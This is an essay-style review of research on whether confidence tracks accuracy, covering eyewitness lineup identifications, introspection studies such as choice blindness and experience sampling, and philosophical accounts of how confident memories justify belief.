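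Confident identifications are less accurate when the suspect stands out in the lineup. Colloff, Wade and Strange tested 8,925 people with culprits who had a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. In unfair lineups, where only the suspect had the feature, confident identifications of suspects were right about 66% of the time, compared with about 86% in fair lineups. Wixted and Wells acknowledge that even 86% is well below the usual figure and that nobody knows why.

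Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault committed by a man who looked strikingly like him. The police had suspected him because he resembled a sketch made with the victim's help. A witness in that position might be sure because they remember the attacker's face well, yet still identify the wrong man. To guard against this, Wixted and Wells recommend choosing lineup fillers who also resemble the sketch.

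Police sometimes show a witness only the suspect instead of a lineup, a procedure called a showup. A showup has no fillers, so any mistaken identification is of the suspect. In *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, Wixted and Mickes (2025) estimated that confident identifications from highly suggestive showups were about 80% accurate. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* examined cases from two American law enforcement agencies and found that police had stronger independent evidence against suspects whom witnesses had identified more confidently, although the evidence was no stronger at the highest level of confidence than at the one below it.

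Accuracy is harder to measure in real lineups, because researchers don't know who is guilty. In a study of 348 lineups in Houston, highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. There were five fillers for every suspect, so these witnesses probably picked about a fifth as many innocent suspects as fillers, or about three. By this rough estimate, 69 of the 72 suspects they picked, or 96%, were guilty.

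The estimate depends on innocent suspects looking no more like the culprit than the fillers did. The researchers showed 30 of the lineups to people who had only read a description of the culprit, and these people picked the suspect 18% of the time, close to the 17% expected by chance. But an innocent suspect can stand out to a witness for other reasons, such as the witness having seen his photograph on social media. Wixted and Mickes fitted a model that allowed for such bias and found no sign of it.

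Accuracy also depends on whom the police put in lineups. The same kind of model suggests that only 35% of the Houston lineups contained a guilty suspect, while most laboratory experiments use 50%. When Wixted and Wells recalculated the results of one experiment for a rate of 35%, confident identifications were about 90% accurate and unconfident ones about 63%. The witnesses' memories and feelings are the same in both calculations, but a confident identification is weaker evidence of guilt if the police choose suspects on a hunch.

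### How feedback inflates confidence

Confidence is much less informative after a witness learns whether the police agree with her. Wells and Bradfield (1998) studied the effect of telling a witness that she has chosen correctly. Wixted and Wells report that a remark as simple as "Good, you identified the suspect" can immediately make a mistaken witness much more confident. A later meta-analysis found an increase of about one standard deviation. Accurate witnesses gain less confidence, so the remark makes confidence a poorer guide to who is right.

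The witness hears the officer's confirming remark after she has made her choice, so the remark can't have improved the memory she used to choose. It does give her a new reason to think she was right, which would be a good reason if the officer knew who committed the crime. But the officer usually knows only whom the police suspect, so a jury that hears both the police's case and the witness's certainty may count the same suspicion twice.

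Feedback also changes how people remember their earlier confidence. In these experiments, researchers ask witnesses how confident they were when they made the identification, before they heard the feedback. Witnesses who received encouraging feedback remember having been surer than they were. They also say they had a better view of the culprit and paid more attention. Most deny that the feedback affected their answers, but they are influenced just as much as those who don't deny it.

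Jennifer Thompson looked at photographs for nearly five minutes before she picked out Ronald Cotton as the man who had raped her, saying, "I think this is the guy." She grew more confident after the police encouraged her, and she identified him with certainty at his trial in 1985. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000, Thompson wrote of her first identification, "I was completely confident. I was sure."

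An officer running a lineup can raise a witness's confidence without meaning to. Garrioch and Brimacombe (2001) had volunteers run lineups from a script and led some of them to believe that a particular person was the culprit. The real culprit was never in the lineup. Witnesses who picked the person the volunteer had in mind were much more confident than witnesses whose volunteer had no such belief. All the volunteers thought they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses thought they had received none. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect can't give the witness this signal.

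Repeatedly going over a memory can also make people more confident in it. Witnesses become more confident when they expect cross-examination and prepare for it, presumably because rehearsal makes the memory more vivid and easier to recall, whether or not it is accurate.

### Objections from other researchers

Researchers disagree about how much weight a witness's first statement of confidence should carry in a particular case, though few now dispute that it can be informative. Sauer, Palmer and Brewer (2019), in *Pitfalls in using eyewitness confidence*, accept that confident identifications are very accurate on average under good conditions. But they argue that this average can mislead someone judging a single identification, because it will often be impossible to know whether the lineup was fair.

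Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence*, object to the claim that a witness's initial confidence matters more than anything else in a case. They also dispute Wixted and Wells's historical argument that in most of the American cases where DNA evidence cleared someone whom a witness had misidentified, the witness was unsure at first. Wixted and Wells had cited a book by Brandon Garrett, who co-wrote the reply.

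Garrett obtained trial records for 161 such cases. In 34 of them, witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first. In others, the witness had initially picked someone else or nobody, or said that she had never seen the culprit's face. At least one of these problems occurred in 91 cases. The records of the other 70 show neither early doubt nor early certainty. Only four of the 161 cases had a complete recording of the identification procedure. Most of the evidence about initial confidence is what witnesses remembered at trial, and feedback distorts that kind of memory.

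Berkowitz and colleagues also argue that a witness's memory may be contaminated before the police arrange a lineup. They imagine a shop clerk who is punched by a customer and later sees a newspaper photograph of a man arrested for a similar attack. The clerk decides that this is the same man and then confidently picks him out of a lineup. Even if the police run the lineup perfectly, the clerk may be recognising him from the photograph rather than from the attack.

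Some witnesses are much poorer judges of their own memory than the averages suggest. People who were bad at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. Children under 11 tend to be overconfident when they are wrong, and confidence is less informative in people aged 40 or older. Researchers can predict accuracy better by combining confidence with how quickly the witness chose and how well she recognises faces. According to *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship*, an identification that is both fast and confident is the most likely to be accurate.

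Wixted, Mickes and colleagues (2021), in *Doing right by the eyewitness evidence*, deny having claimed that "confidence trumps all" and say their critics took quotations out of context. Wixted and Mickes (2025) again reject that claim and say each case needs to be judged individually. But they still think confident mistakes are rare on a first, properly conducted test.

### Witnesses who had a poor view

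The remaining dispute is largely about witnesses who saw the culprit badly. If they don't realise how poor their view was, they may be just as confident as other witnesses but much less accurate. Wixted and Mickes examined this using an online experiment by Ayala and colleagues (2025), in which 6,230 people saw a culprit at simulated distances of 10 to 210 feet. Across all distances, about 97% of confidently identified suspects were guilty.

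People seemed to know when they had seen too little. At 10 feet, 33% of them confidently identified a suspect. At 210 feet fewer than 3% did, but their accuracy was still 89%. Wixted and Mickes suggest this is because people who had a poor view need a stronger sense of recognition before they say they are sure.

The feeling of confidence seems less reliable when choices of fillers are counted. At 210 feet, almost half of all confident choices were fillers, so a person who felt sure she recognised someone at that distance was wrong about half the time or more. The 89% is much higher because most of the mistakes were choices of fillers, whom the police would have known to be innocent.

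In a similar experiment by Lockamyeir and colleagues (2020), the longest distance was only 20 metres (about 66 feet), but people could barely tell guilty suspects from innocent ones. Confident identifications of suspects were 63% accurate. Wixted and Mickes point out that this figure is based on only 19 identifications, so a few careless participants could have lowered it considerably. The 89% figure has the same weakness, since it is based on 33 identifications.

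Real witnesses may also be more cautious than volunteers, because they can avoid a lineup by telling the police that they didn't get a good look. In Houston, all the crimes were robberies, most involved a weapon, and in most cases the witness and the suspect were of different races, which makes faces harder to recognise. The estimated accuracy of confident identifications was still about 97%, assuming that half the lineups contained a guilty suspect. No field study has tested witnesses whose view was as poor as in the most difficult laboratory conditions.

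## Confidence in reports about one's own mind

DNA evidence can show that a confident witness picked the wrong man, but no record shows why she picked him or how clearly she could picture the attacker. Researchers can indirectly check what people say about their reasons by controlling what influences their choices. Reports of pains and mental images are harder to check, because only the person reporting them has the experience.

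### Explaining one's own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. Their experiments compared people who saw something with similar people who did not. If the two groups behaved differently, what the first group saw must have influenced at least some of them, whatever they said.

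In one experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". When they later had to name a detergent, the pair made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the share of expected answers doubled from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

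In another study, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and when the interviewer suggested that it might have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

People also named causes that had no effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55% of the students said it had lowered at least one rating.

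An older experiment by Norman Maier shows how readily people accept a false cause. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold both at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord moving. They then thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some participants had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help people solve the problem, but all of these participants said that the twirling had helped and the moving cord had not.

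### The observer's explanation

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour by judging which causes seem plausible, as they would to explain anyone else's. If so, an observer who knows only the situation should give much the same explanations.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having participants read a woman's application to work at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts about her, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and then said how each fact had affected their judgements. Observers, who never saw the application, predicted how such facts would affect their own judgements. The table shows the correlations.

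| Judgement | Participants' explanations and observers' predictions | Participants' explanations and the actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

Participants were right about what had affected their judgements of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose predictions correlated at .98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even an accurate explanation is no evidence of introspection unless it is more accurate than an observer's. Koriat applied a similar standard to feelings of knowing.

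The correlations are less decisive than they look because each one compares group averages for only five facts, and averages can hide what individuals know about themselves. Critics who reanalysed the data found evidence that participants had some access to their own processes. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they had not tested people trained to attend to their thinking as it happened, and that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish.

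Nisbett and Wilson also predicted that people should feel surest of an explanation when there are few possible causes, when one of them stands out and is highly plausible, and when that cause has accompanied the same result before. None of these conditions requires the cause to have had any effect, so a person could be very confident and wrong. They called the prediction testable but supported it by appealing to the reader's own introspection.

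### Causes and current states

These experiments concern whether people know what caused their judgements, and people who don't may still know what their judgements are. A shopper can be wrong about why she prefers a pair of stockings but right that she prefers it. Nisbett and Wilson accepted this, writing that people know what they are attending to and what sensations they have, and know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans.

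Such knowledge can help a person explain her own behaviour better than an observer could. She may know that she has always hated being slapped on the back by strangers, or that she never noticed the music at a party. Nisbett and Wilson argued that she uses this knowledge to infer the cause of her behaviour and does not observe the cause itself. They also thought it helps explain why people are so sure of their reasons, because people confuse the thoughts they had along the way with the process that produced the answer. An acquaintance of theirs, for example, claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same, but this does not explain how he remembered his uncle's surname.

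### Defending a choice one did not make

Group comparisons can't show which individuals gave a false explanation. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify them. They showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on three of these trials he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

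Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time. Including what they said in interviews afterwards raises the total to at most 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but even then, with dissimilar faces, they immediately noticed no more than 27%. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson et al. (2006) repeated the experiment with 80 people, who detected 27.5% of the swaps.

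Raters who did not know which choices had been swapped scored the explanations for certainty, emotion and detail on five-point scales, and found no difference between swapped and genuine choices. Participants were moderately confident in both cases, with an average certainty score of 3.3. After a swap, some participants gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had rejected, as when a person who had picked a blonde woman praised the dark hair of the woman in the photograph. A few described the face they had chosen instead, for example by mentioning a smile when the woman in the photograph looked solemn. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those explanations.

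The participants also overestimated their ability to notice a swap. When the experimenters described a study with swapped photographs to those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed the swaps.

The effect, called choice blindness, also occurs with food and drink. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) secretly swapped jams and teas that people had just chosen and were sampling again. People detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams tasted as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In work for a thesis at Lund University, Vogel found that people still missed false feedback about their choices when told to look for it, although Johansson and colleagues had expected most people to spot the swapped faces if they were looking for swaps.

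A person who confidently defends the wrong face may be mistaken about which face she prefers. Or being told that she chose this face may have changed her preference, in which case she is right about what she likes now and wrong only about the past. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) found that when people chose between the same faces again, they picked the originally rejected faces more often after a swap. At least some of the false explanations therefore seem to have created real preferences.

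### Returning to the moment of choice

Asking someone "Why did you choose her?" while handing them a photograph invites them to look for reasons in the photograph. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with 30 students but used a different kind of interview after one of the three swaps. The interviewer laid the photograph face down and asked the student to return in memory to the moment she first saw the two faces. He then asked what she had looked at first, what happened next and how she knew that she had decided. He avoided asking why she had made the choice and did not suggest any details of the faces.

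After a guided interview lasting 17 to 45 minutes, the student turned the photograph over. Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after these interviews, compared with 16 of 48 (33%) after the usual question. Many of these detections came only during questioning at the end of the experiment. Students noticed 32% of the swaps immediately after a guided interview and 10% immediately after the usual question.

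This is a large difference, especially since a longer delay would normally make a face harder to remember. However, the interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues deliberately kept this feature of the original method and checked the recordings for hints about the faces, but this check can't rule out influence through tone or manner.

A more serious problem is that noticing a swap requires only a memory of the face. Petitmengin and colleagues infer that the students' descriptions of how they chose were reliable too, because they came from the same act of remembering. But an interviewer who had people picture the face repeatedly, without asking about their choice, might have helped them notice just as many swaps.

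The students' decision times, which the researchers measured, support the descriptions more directly. Students who described a choice as immediate had taken 1.2 seconds on average, and those who described having trouble deciding had taken 4.5 seconds. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest also recording people's eye movements to check whether someone who says she looked at the left-hand face first really did.

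### Mistakes about present experience

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people also make "gross, enduring mistakes" about their current conscious experiences, even in calm and favourable conditions. Nisbett and Wilson thought these were the mental states people knew best.

One of his examples is mental imagery. Most people can picture the front of their house and are sure they are doing so. But they often struggle to say how much of the house they picture at once, whether the edges of the image are sharp, or whether the door has a definite colour before they think about its colour. The image is present while they answer, so poor memory can't easily explain the difficulty.

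Schwitzgebel's other well-known example is peripheral vision. Many people think they see a wide area clearly, with some blurring towards the edges. He asks them to fix their eyes on a point straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side. The card has to come surprisingly close to the centre before they can identify it, and many then conclude that only a small area was ever clear. As with conflicting accounts of a flashbulb memory, at least one of their two reports must be wrong, and they had long been confident of the first.

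The card doesn't settle which report was wrong, because it tests what people can identify, and a card can seem clear to someone who can't read it. Morales, in *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, discusses evidence that experience of the periphery can be richer than the information the eyes supply, an effect called subjective inflation. People are overconfident about what they can distinguish at the edges of vision and may fail to notice drastic changes there. If experience is inflated in this way, a person who says that the whole scene looks detailed is describing her experience correctly but is mistaken about how much she can see.

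Defenders of introspection often use easier examples, such as strong pain or a patch of bright colour in the centre of vision. Schwitzgebel agrees that people are rarely badly wrong about these, but says using only such cases "rigs the game". *Introspective Insecurity* defends a kind of optimism against him, but doesn't treat introspection as infallible. The disagreement is partly about which experiences are typical. Schwitzgebel does not want to abandon introspection, and in *Reply to Kriegel, Smithies, and Spener* (2013) he describes himself as its "despairing and conflicted friend".

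### Sampling single moments

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt agrees that people are often wrong about what their experience is like in general. Someone who has heard that people think in words may say that she always does. In Hurlburt's method, descriptive experience sampling, participants report on single moments instead. They carry a beeper that sounds at random during the day, and they immediately note what they were experiencing just before it sounded. An interviewer goes through the notes with them within about a day, tries not to suggest answers, and treats the first few sessions as practice.

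This removes several sources of error. The random beep stops people from choosing moments that fit their theories, the delay is short, and people are asked what was happening rather than why. In *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel used the method with a young woman they call Melanie, and both questioned her about the same moments. At the end, Hurlburt was still optimistic about her accuracy and Schwitzgebel was still pessimistic. Careful questioning could make her reports more precise, but they had nothing independent to compare the reports with.

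Hurlburt's interviewers treat phrases such as "I guess" or "it was sort of like" as possible signs that a person is theorising about their experience instead of describing it. In effect, they use expressed confidence as evidence of accuracy. Choice blindness suggests some caution, because Johansson's participants defended faces they had rejected in as much detail and with as much certainty as faces they had chosen. However, Hurlburt's participants, unlike Johansson's, have practised describing their experience.

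### When a word feels right

Some methods rely on confidence even more directly. The philosopher and psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin developed one called Focusing, which he described in a 1978 book of that name. A person attends to the vague bodily feeling that a problem gives her, which Gendlin called a felt sense. She waits for a word or image, perhaps "heavy" or "trapped", and compares it with the feeling. If it doesn't fit, she waits for another. When one fits, she feels a release of tension, which Gendlin called a felt shift.

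He compared this to a traveller on a plane who is uneasy because she has forgotten something. She thinks of a party she should have declined, but the unease remains. Then she thinks of the photographs she meant to bring and immediately feels relief. Her rejection of the first plausible answer suggests that her feeling contained some information. In this case, she can also check her answer by looking in her suitcase.

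Someone who decides that she feels "trapped" in her job cannot check that description as she could check what is in a suitcase. Her relief at finding the word could mean that it describes the feeling accurately, or only that she has stopped searching. Some of Petitmengin's students reported a similar relief, including easier breathing, when they settled on a face, but their relief accompanied the end of a decision that had no correct answer. The aha experiments are another reason for caution, because false insights felt almost as strong as true ones.

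Gendlin thought that finding the right word for a feeling changes the feeling as well as describing it. If so, the original feeling is gone by the time the person judges that the word fits, so she can't check her judgment by comparing the two again.

Much of the evidence for Focusing comes from psychotherapy research, which has linked better outcomes to clients' ability to speak from their immediate feelings. That is a good reason to value the method as therapy, but people can benefit from a description that is wrong. To test accuracy, researchers would need to produce the feeling themselves. They could secretly make some people tense with caffeine and others with bad news, offer everyone both explanations, and see whether the true one feels like a better fit.

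### Calibrating introspection through abilities

A scientist can test a new thermometer against a trusted one, but no trusted instrument exists for measuring experiences. Spener (2015), in *Calibrating Introspection*, proposes testing introspection through tasks that people do well only if they judge their own experience correctly. Success at such a task is evidence that the person's introspection works under those conditions.

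In an eye test, for example, the optician asks which of two lenses makes the letters look sharper, and the patient answers by attending to how they look. If she often judged this wrongly, she would end up with glasses that didn't help her. If her glasses do help, that supports her reports about blur in that setting, but not her reports about whether her mental images are blurred, because nothing she does depends on getting those right.

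Spener's approach implies that equally confident reports can deserve different amounts of trust. Confidence should be most informative where people have long relied on a particular kind of judgement and mistakes have had consequences. Elsewhere, a person could be just as sure without having had the chance to discover she was wrong. A sceptic can reply that some of these judgements may not need introspection. The patient at an eye test may just be judging the letters, in which case the fact that her glasses work shows only that she sees well enough to compare them.

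McKilliam argues in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* that researchers can find errors in introspective reports, even in hard cases such as imagery, by looking for regular patterns linking reports to other measurements. For example, most people's pupils narrow slightly when they imagine something bright. Kay and colleagues reported in 2022 that the narrowing was greater when people called their images more vivid, and found no sign of it in a group who said they had no visual imagery. If many such measures agreed with one another but not with a person's report, the best explanation might be that her report was wrong, however sure she was.

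### Introspection as signal detection

Morales assumes that introspection is an ordinary capacity that works better in some conditions than in others, and models it with signal detection theory. Morales calls the intensity of a conscious experience its mental strength. When a person attends to the experience, it produces an internal response that is usually stronger for more intense experiences but varies because of noise. If the response passes a threshold, she judges that she is having the experience.

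Morales uses the theory's ideas more than its mathematics, but invented numbers make the predictions easier to see. Suppose a dental patient's internal response averages 5 when she is in strong pain, 2 when she is in mild pain and 0 when she is in no pain, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. She says she is in pain if the response is above 1.5, and feels sure of her answer if the response is more than 1 away from that threshold.

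| | Strong pain | Mild pain | No pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure that she is in pain | 99.4% | 30.9% | 0.6% |
| Thinks she is in pain but is unsure | 0.6% | 38.3% | 6.1% |
| Thinks she is not in pain but is unsure | 0.02% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Sure that she is not in pain | under 0.01% | 6.7% | 69.1% |

She almost never misses a strong pain, but she misses a mild one 31% of the time. When she is sure about a mild pain, she is right 82% of the time, compared with 61% when she is unsure. Her confidence is therefore informative, and her confident mistakes are mostly about faint experiences. This fits the examples each side favours, since defenders of introspection cite strong pains and Schwitzgebel cites faint images and the edges of vision.

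Her reports also depend on her thresholds. If she knows that painkillers take hours to work, she may lower the threshold for pain from 1.5 to 1. She will then miss only 16% of mild pains, but she will also report pain 16% of the times she has none, up from 7%. Morales uses this to explain why some dental patients cry out in pain although an anaesthetic has numbed the tooth. Fear may lower their threshold, or vibration from the drill may strengthen the internal response. Either could produce a false report that the patient is sure of.

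The threshold for feeling sure can also move without affecting how well the patient detects pain. If she felt sure whenever the response was 0.25 away from the original threshold, she would be confidently wrong about 23% of mild pains instead of 7%. Morales suggests that people set this threshold low for introspection, which would explain why they so rarely doubt their reports about their own experience. High confidence would then be normal for introspection and weak evidence that it is working well.

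The model's main difficulty is that nobody can fill in such a table for a real patient. In a vision experiment, the researcher knows whether the dots moved left or right. To count missed pains, she would need to know that a patient was in pain despite sincerely denying it. Many people also doubt that pain can go unnoticed. Morales replies that this intuition is itself a product of introspection, so it can't show that introspection never fails.

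### Introspective psychophysics

Researchers can still test whether reports change as such a model predicts. In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner and others founded psychophysics by measuring how sensations vary with physical stimuli, although they could not observe anyone's sensations directly. In 2025, the cognitive scientist Megan Peters proposed extending this approach to what she calls introspective psychophysics. Researchers would vary a stimulus in small steps, record both performance and reports of qualities such as vividness and confidence, and model how the reports arise. They would also measure the noise and distortion in the reports.

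On this approach, confidence should follow regular curves as an experience becomes stronger or weaker, but it need not follow the same curve as accuracy. In experiments that Morales describes, people saw pairs of visual displays with the same ratio of signal to noise, but one display had more of both. They identified the signal equally well in both displays but were more confident about the stronger one, which also looked more intense.

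People were no more accurate, so their extra confidence was misplaced as a judgement about being right. But it may have reflected a real difference in their experience. If so, someone who said "I'm surer of this one" would be wrong about her chances of being right, but her report would still be evidence of how the display looked to her.

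## When a confident report justifies belief

A confident report supports a claim only if the report is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If someone asked to name the capital of Australia says "I'm sure it's Sydney," the answer is good evidence that the name came to mind easily, but poor evidence that Sydney is the capital.

Statisticians call this comparison the law of likelihood. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) rejects it as an account of evidence but gives the standard statement, that data support one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which many statisticians use to measure the strength of the evidence. A ratio above 1 favors the first hypothesis, a ratio below 1 favors the second, and a ratio of 1 favors neither.

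One report can have several ratios, as an invented example shows. Suppose people answer two sets of quiz questions, and their confidence depends only on how easily each answer comes to mind. They are confident in 90% of the answers that come easily and 10% of the rest. In the ordinary set, 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong answers come easily. In the deceptive set, where the questions tend to bring wrong answers to mind, 25% of right answers and 50% of wrong answers come easily. People get 60% of the ordinary questions right and 20% of the deceptive ones.

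When someone answers an ordinary question correctly, the chance that she is confident is (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1), or 70%. The same method gives the other figures.

| Hypothesis | Chance of confidence if true | Chance of confidence if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability before the report | Probability after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question: the answer came easily | 90% | 10% | 9 | 55% | 92% |
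| Ordinary question: the answer is right | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 60% | 78% |
| Deceptive question: the answer came easily | 90% | 10% | 9 | 45% | 88% |
| Deceptive question: the answer is right | 30% | 50% | 0.6 | 20% | 13% |

A confident report is strong evidence that the answer came easily, whether the question is ordinary or deceptive. It is moderate evidence that the answer is true for ordinary questions, but evidence against it for deceptive ones. A listener often can't tell which kind of question it is. If nine questions in ten are ordinary, a confident report raises the chance that an answer is right from 56% to 72%. The 72% figure is correct on average but far too high for the deceptive questions.

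In this example, a listener who had timed the answers would learn nothing more from the speaker's confidence. Once she knew an answer to an ordinary question had come easily, she would put its chance of being right at 82%, however sure the speaker sounded. In real life, confidence also reflects things a listener can't time, such as how well the answer fits with what the speaker knows.

Even a high likelihood ratio may leave a hypothesis improbable. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) gives a reviewer's calculation that covers all possible statements, including those a person has never encountered. Suppose that one statement in 1,000 is true, and that a third of true statements but only one in 1,000 false ones are easy to process. Ease then multiplies the odds of truth by 333, yet an easy statement is true only about a quarter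 of the time. Some statisticians, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* calls likelihoodists, report only the ratio. Someone deciding whether to believe a witness also needs to know how likely the claim was to begin with.

### Seeming to remember

The woman who is sure that she locked her front door has no such figures for her own memory. According to the philosopher John Pollock, she doesn't need them. In his view, which Teroni calls the Memory Impression Theory in *The Epistemological Disunity of Memory*, seeming to remember locking the door justifies her in believing that she did. She can lose this default justification if she learns something that undermines it, for example that she had only pictured locking up while she ate breakfast.

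The view explains how people can be justified in believing things they learned long ago. Most people who know that Paris is the capital of France can't say where they learned it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* calls this the problem of forgotten evidence. If justified belief required still having the original evidence, people would have to give up most of what they know.

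But the view may be too generous. Schroer discusses a common objection in *Memory Foundationalism and the Problem of Unforgotten Carelessness*. Suppose a man carelessly believes a rumour and later seems to remember it as a fact. He appears to have gained a justification he originally lacked, merely because time has passed.

Huemer (1999), in *The Problem of Memory Knowledge*, avoids this result by denying that a memory experience can justify a belief on its own. Huemer holds that the man must have had a good reason to adopt the belief, and that seeming to remember it then helps to justify keeping it. A belief based on a rumour fails this condition, but the man may be unable to tell, because a rumour whose source he has forgotten can feel just like something he learned from an encyclopedia.

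Teng raises a different problem in *The Justificatory Power of Memory Experience*. Teng imagines a man called Ang, whose city requires masks in public. When someone asks Ang whether he complied, his wish to think well of himself makes him remember wearing a mask on a recent walk when he didn't. The wish works unconsciously, so he has no reason to distrust the memory. Teng argues that the memory still doesn't justify his belief that he wore one, because a wish is not evidence. Teng also cites studies in which real college students remembered getting more A grades in high school than they had.

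A defender of Pollock can reply that Ang is being reasonable, since he has no other evidence. But a listener who knew about the wish should give his report little weight. If Ang would have remembered wearing a mask whether or not he had worn one, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Pollock's view is more plausible as an account of what Ang may believe than of what others can infer from his confidence.

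### Reliable processes

Reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. A feeling of confidence therefore justifies a belief only if relying on such feelings usually leads to the truth, whether or not the person knows that it does.

Michaelian (2012), in *Metacognition and Endorsement*, applies this to memory in two stages. Memory first produces some information, and a monitor then accepts or rejects it, often using cues such as ease. Suppose that only 40% of the information is accurate, and that the monitor accepts 80% of what is accurate and rejects 80% of what is not. The share of resulting beliefs that are true is:

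(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

An imperfect monitor can turn a poor source into a fairly good one. But if a second monitor accepted 75% of accurate information and rejected only 35% of inaccurate information, just 43% of what it accepted would be accurate. Acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 4 for the first monitor and 1.15 for the second. Even the first monitor, though, discards a fifth of the accurate memories.

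Reber and Unkelbach ask whether the ease of processing a statement is a reliable cue to its truth. People are more likely to believe a statement if they have encountered it before, or if it is easier to read because the text contrasts strongly with the background. In one experiment, Begg and colleagues told participants that everything a particular speaker said was false, yet participants later judged the speaker's statements true more often than new ones.

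Reber and Unkelbach argue that people are still justified in relying on ease of processing if most of the statements they encounter are true. They assume in their calculation that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process. But then the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 among statements a person has encountered, so ease doesn't help distinguish true statements from false ones. People who trusted it would mostly be right only because most of the statements they encountered were true.

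Two of Reber and Unkelbach's other suggestions, if correct, would make ease a better sign of truth. A question about the height of a pyramid has one true answer and countless false ones, so people may meet the true one more often than any particular false one. True statements also fit together, and other experiments suggest that people process coherent material more easily. But Reber and Unkelbach had little evidence about how often the statements people meet in daily life are true. They also set a low standard, counting ease as reliable if it leads to correct judgements more than half the time. Michaelian thinks a process must do significantly better than that to produce knowledge.

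Teng doubts that memory is highly reliable. The process that makes people falsely remember words that were not on a list may also affect everyday memory. Family members often disagree about events they all attended, even though each person's memory has passed their own monitoring. Teng argues that if justification requires high reliability, people may not be justified in many of their ordinary beliefs about the past.

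The evidence for a general suspicion of memory is mixed. Disagreements show that someone is wrong, but people may notice them more than agreement. People also recalled a gallery tour very accurately in free recall, which counts against the suspicion, although the conditions were favourable.

It is also hard to say which process a reliabilist should assess. Frise (2018), in *Metacognition As Evidence for Evidentialism*, raises this generality problem as one of several objections. In the quiz example, someone may confidently give a wrong answer to a deceptive question. The process she used is right 72% of the time if it is defined to cover all the questions, but 13% of the time if it is defined to cover only deceptive ones. A reliabilist can't say whether she is justified until something determines which definition to use.

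Frise prefers to treat the feelings themselves as evidence. Suppose Smith is trying to remember who the first US postmaster general was. "Benjamin Franklin" comes to mind quickly, and Smith feels that he knows the answer. The best explanation available to him is that he once learned this and that it is true, so the feelings support his answer even if he doesn't work the explanation out.

On this account, a person who feels sure that Sydney is Australia's capital may also be justified, at least until she realises that famous cities come to mind easily whether or not they are capitals. She would then have another explanation for why Sydney came to mind so easily, and her feeling would support her belief less. A likelihood ratio falls for the same reason, because the more ways confidence can arise when an answer is false, the weaker it is as evidence that the answer is true.

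### Are these feelings about the mind?

When a woman feels that she knows a name, she may say "It's in there somewhere", as if she had looked into her memory and found it. Philosophers dispute whether the feeling is about her mind. The psychologist John Flavell considered a feeling of knowing a judgement about what one knows, and therefore a thought about a mental state. Proust (2019) objects that defining metacognition as thought about mental states assumes an answer to a question that research should settle. Thinking about one's own knowledge requires concepts such as the self, which some creatures that monitor their own performance may lack.

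In *The nature of epistemic feelings*, Arango-Muñoz (2014) points to young children and animals that seem to feel uncertain and act on it without being able to think about their own minds. The paper argues that having such a feeling is not introspection. The feeling is pleasant or unpleasant and prompts a mental action. For example, a feeling of knowing prompts a search of memory, and a feeling of error prompts rechecking the answer. According to *The Extension of the Indicator-Function of Feelings*, Proust similarly holds that feelings become positive or negative when an activity goes better or worse than expected.

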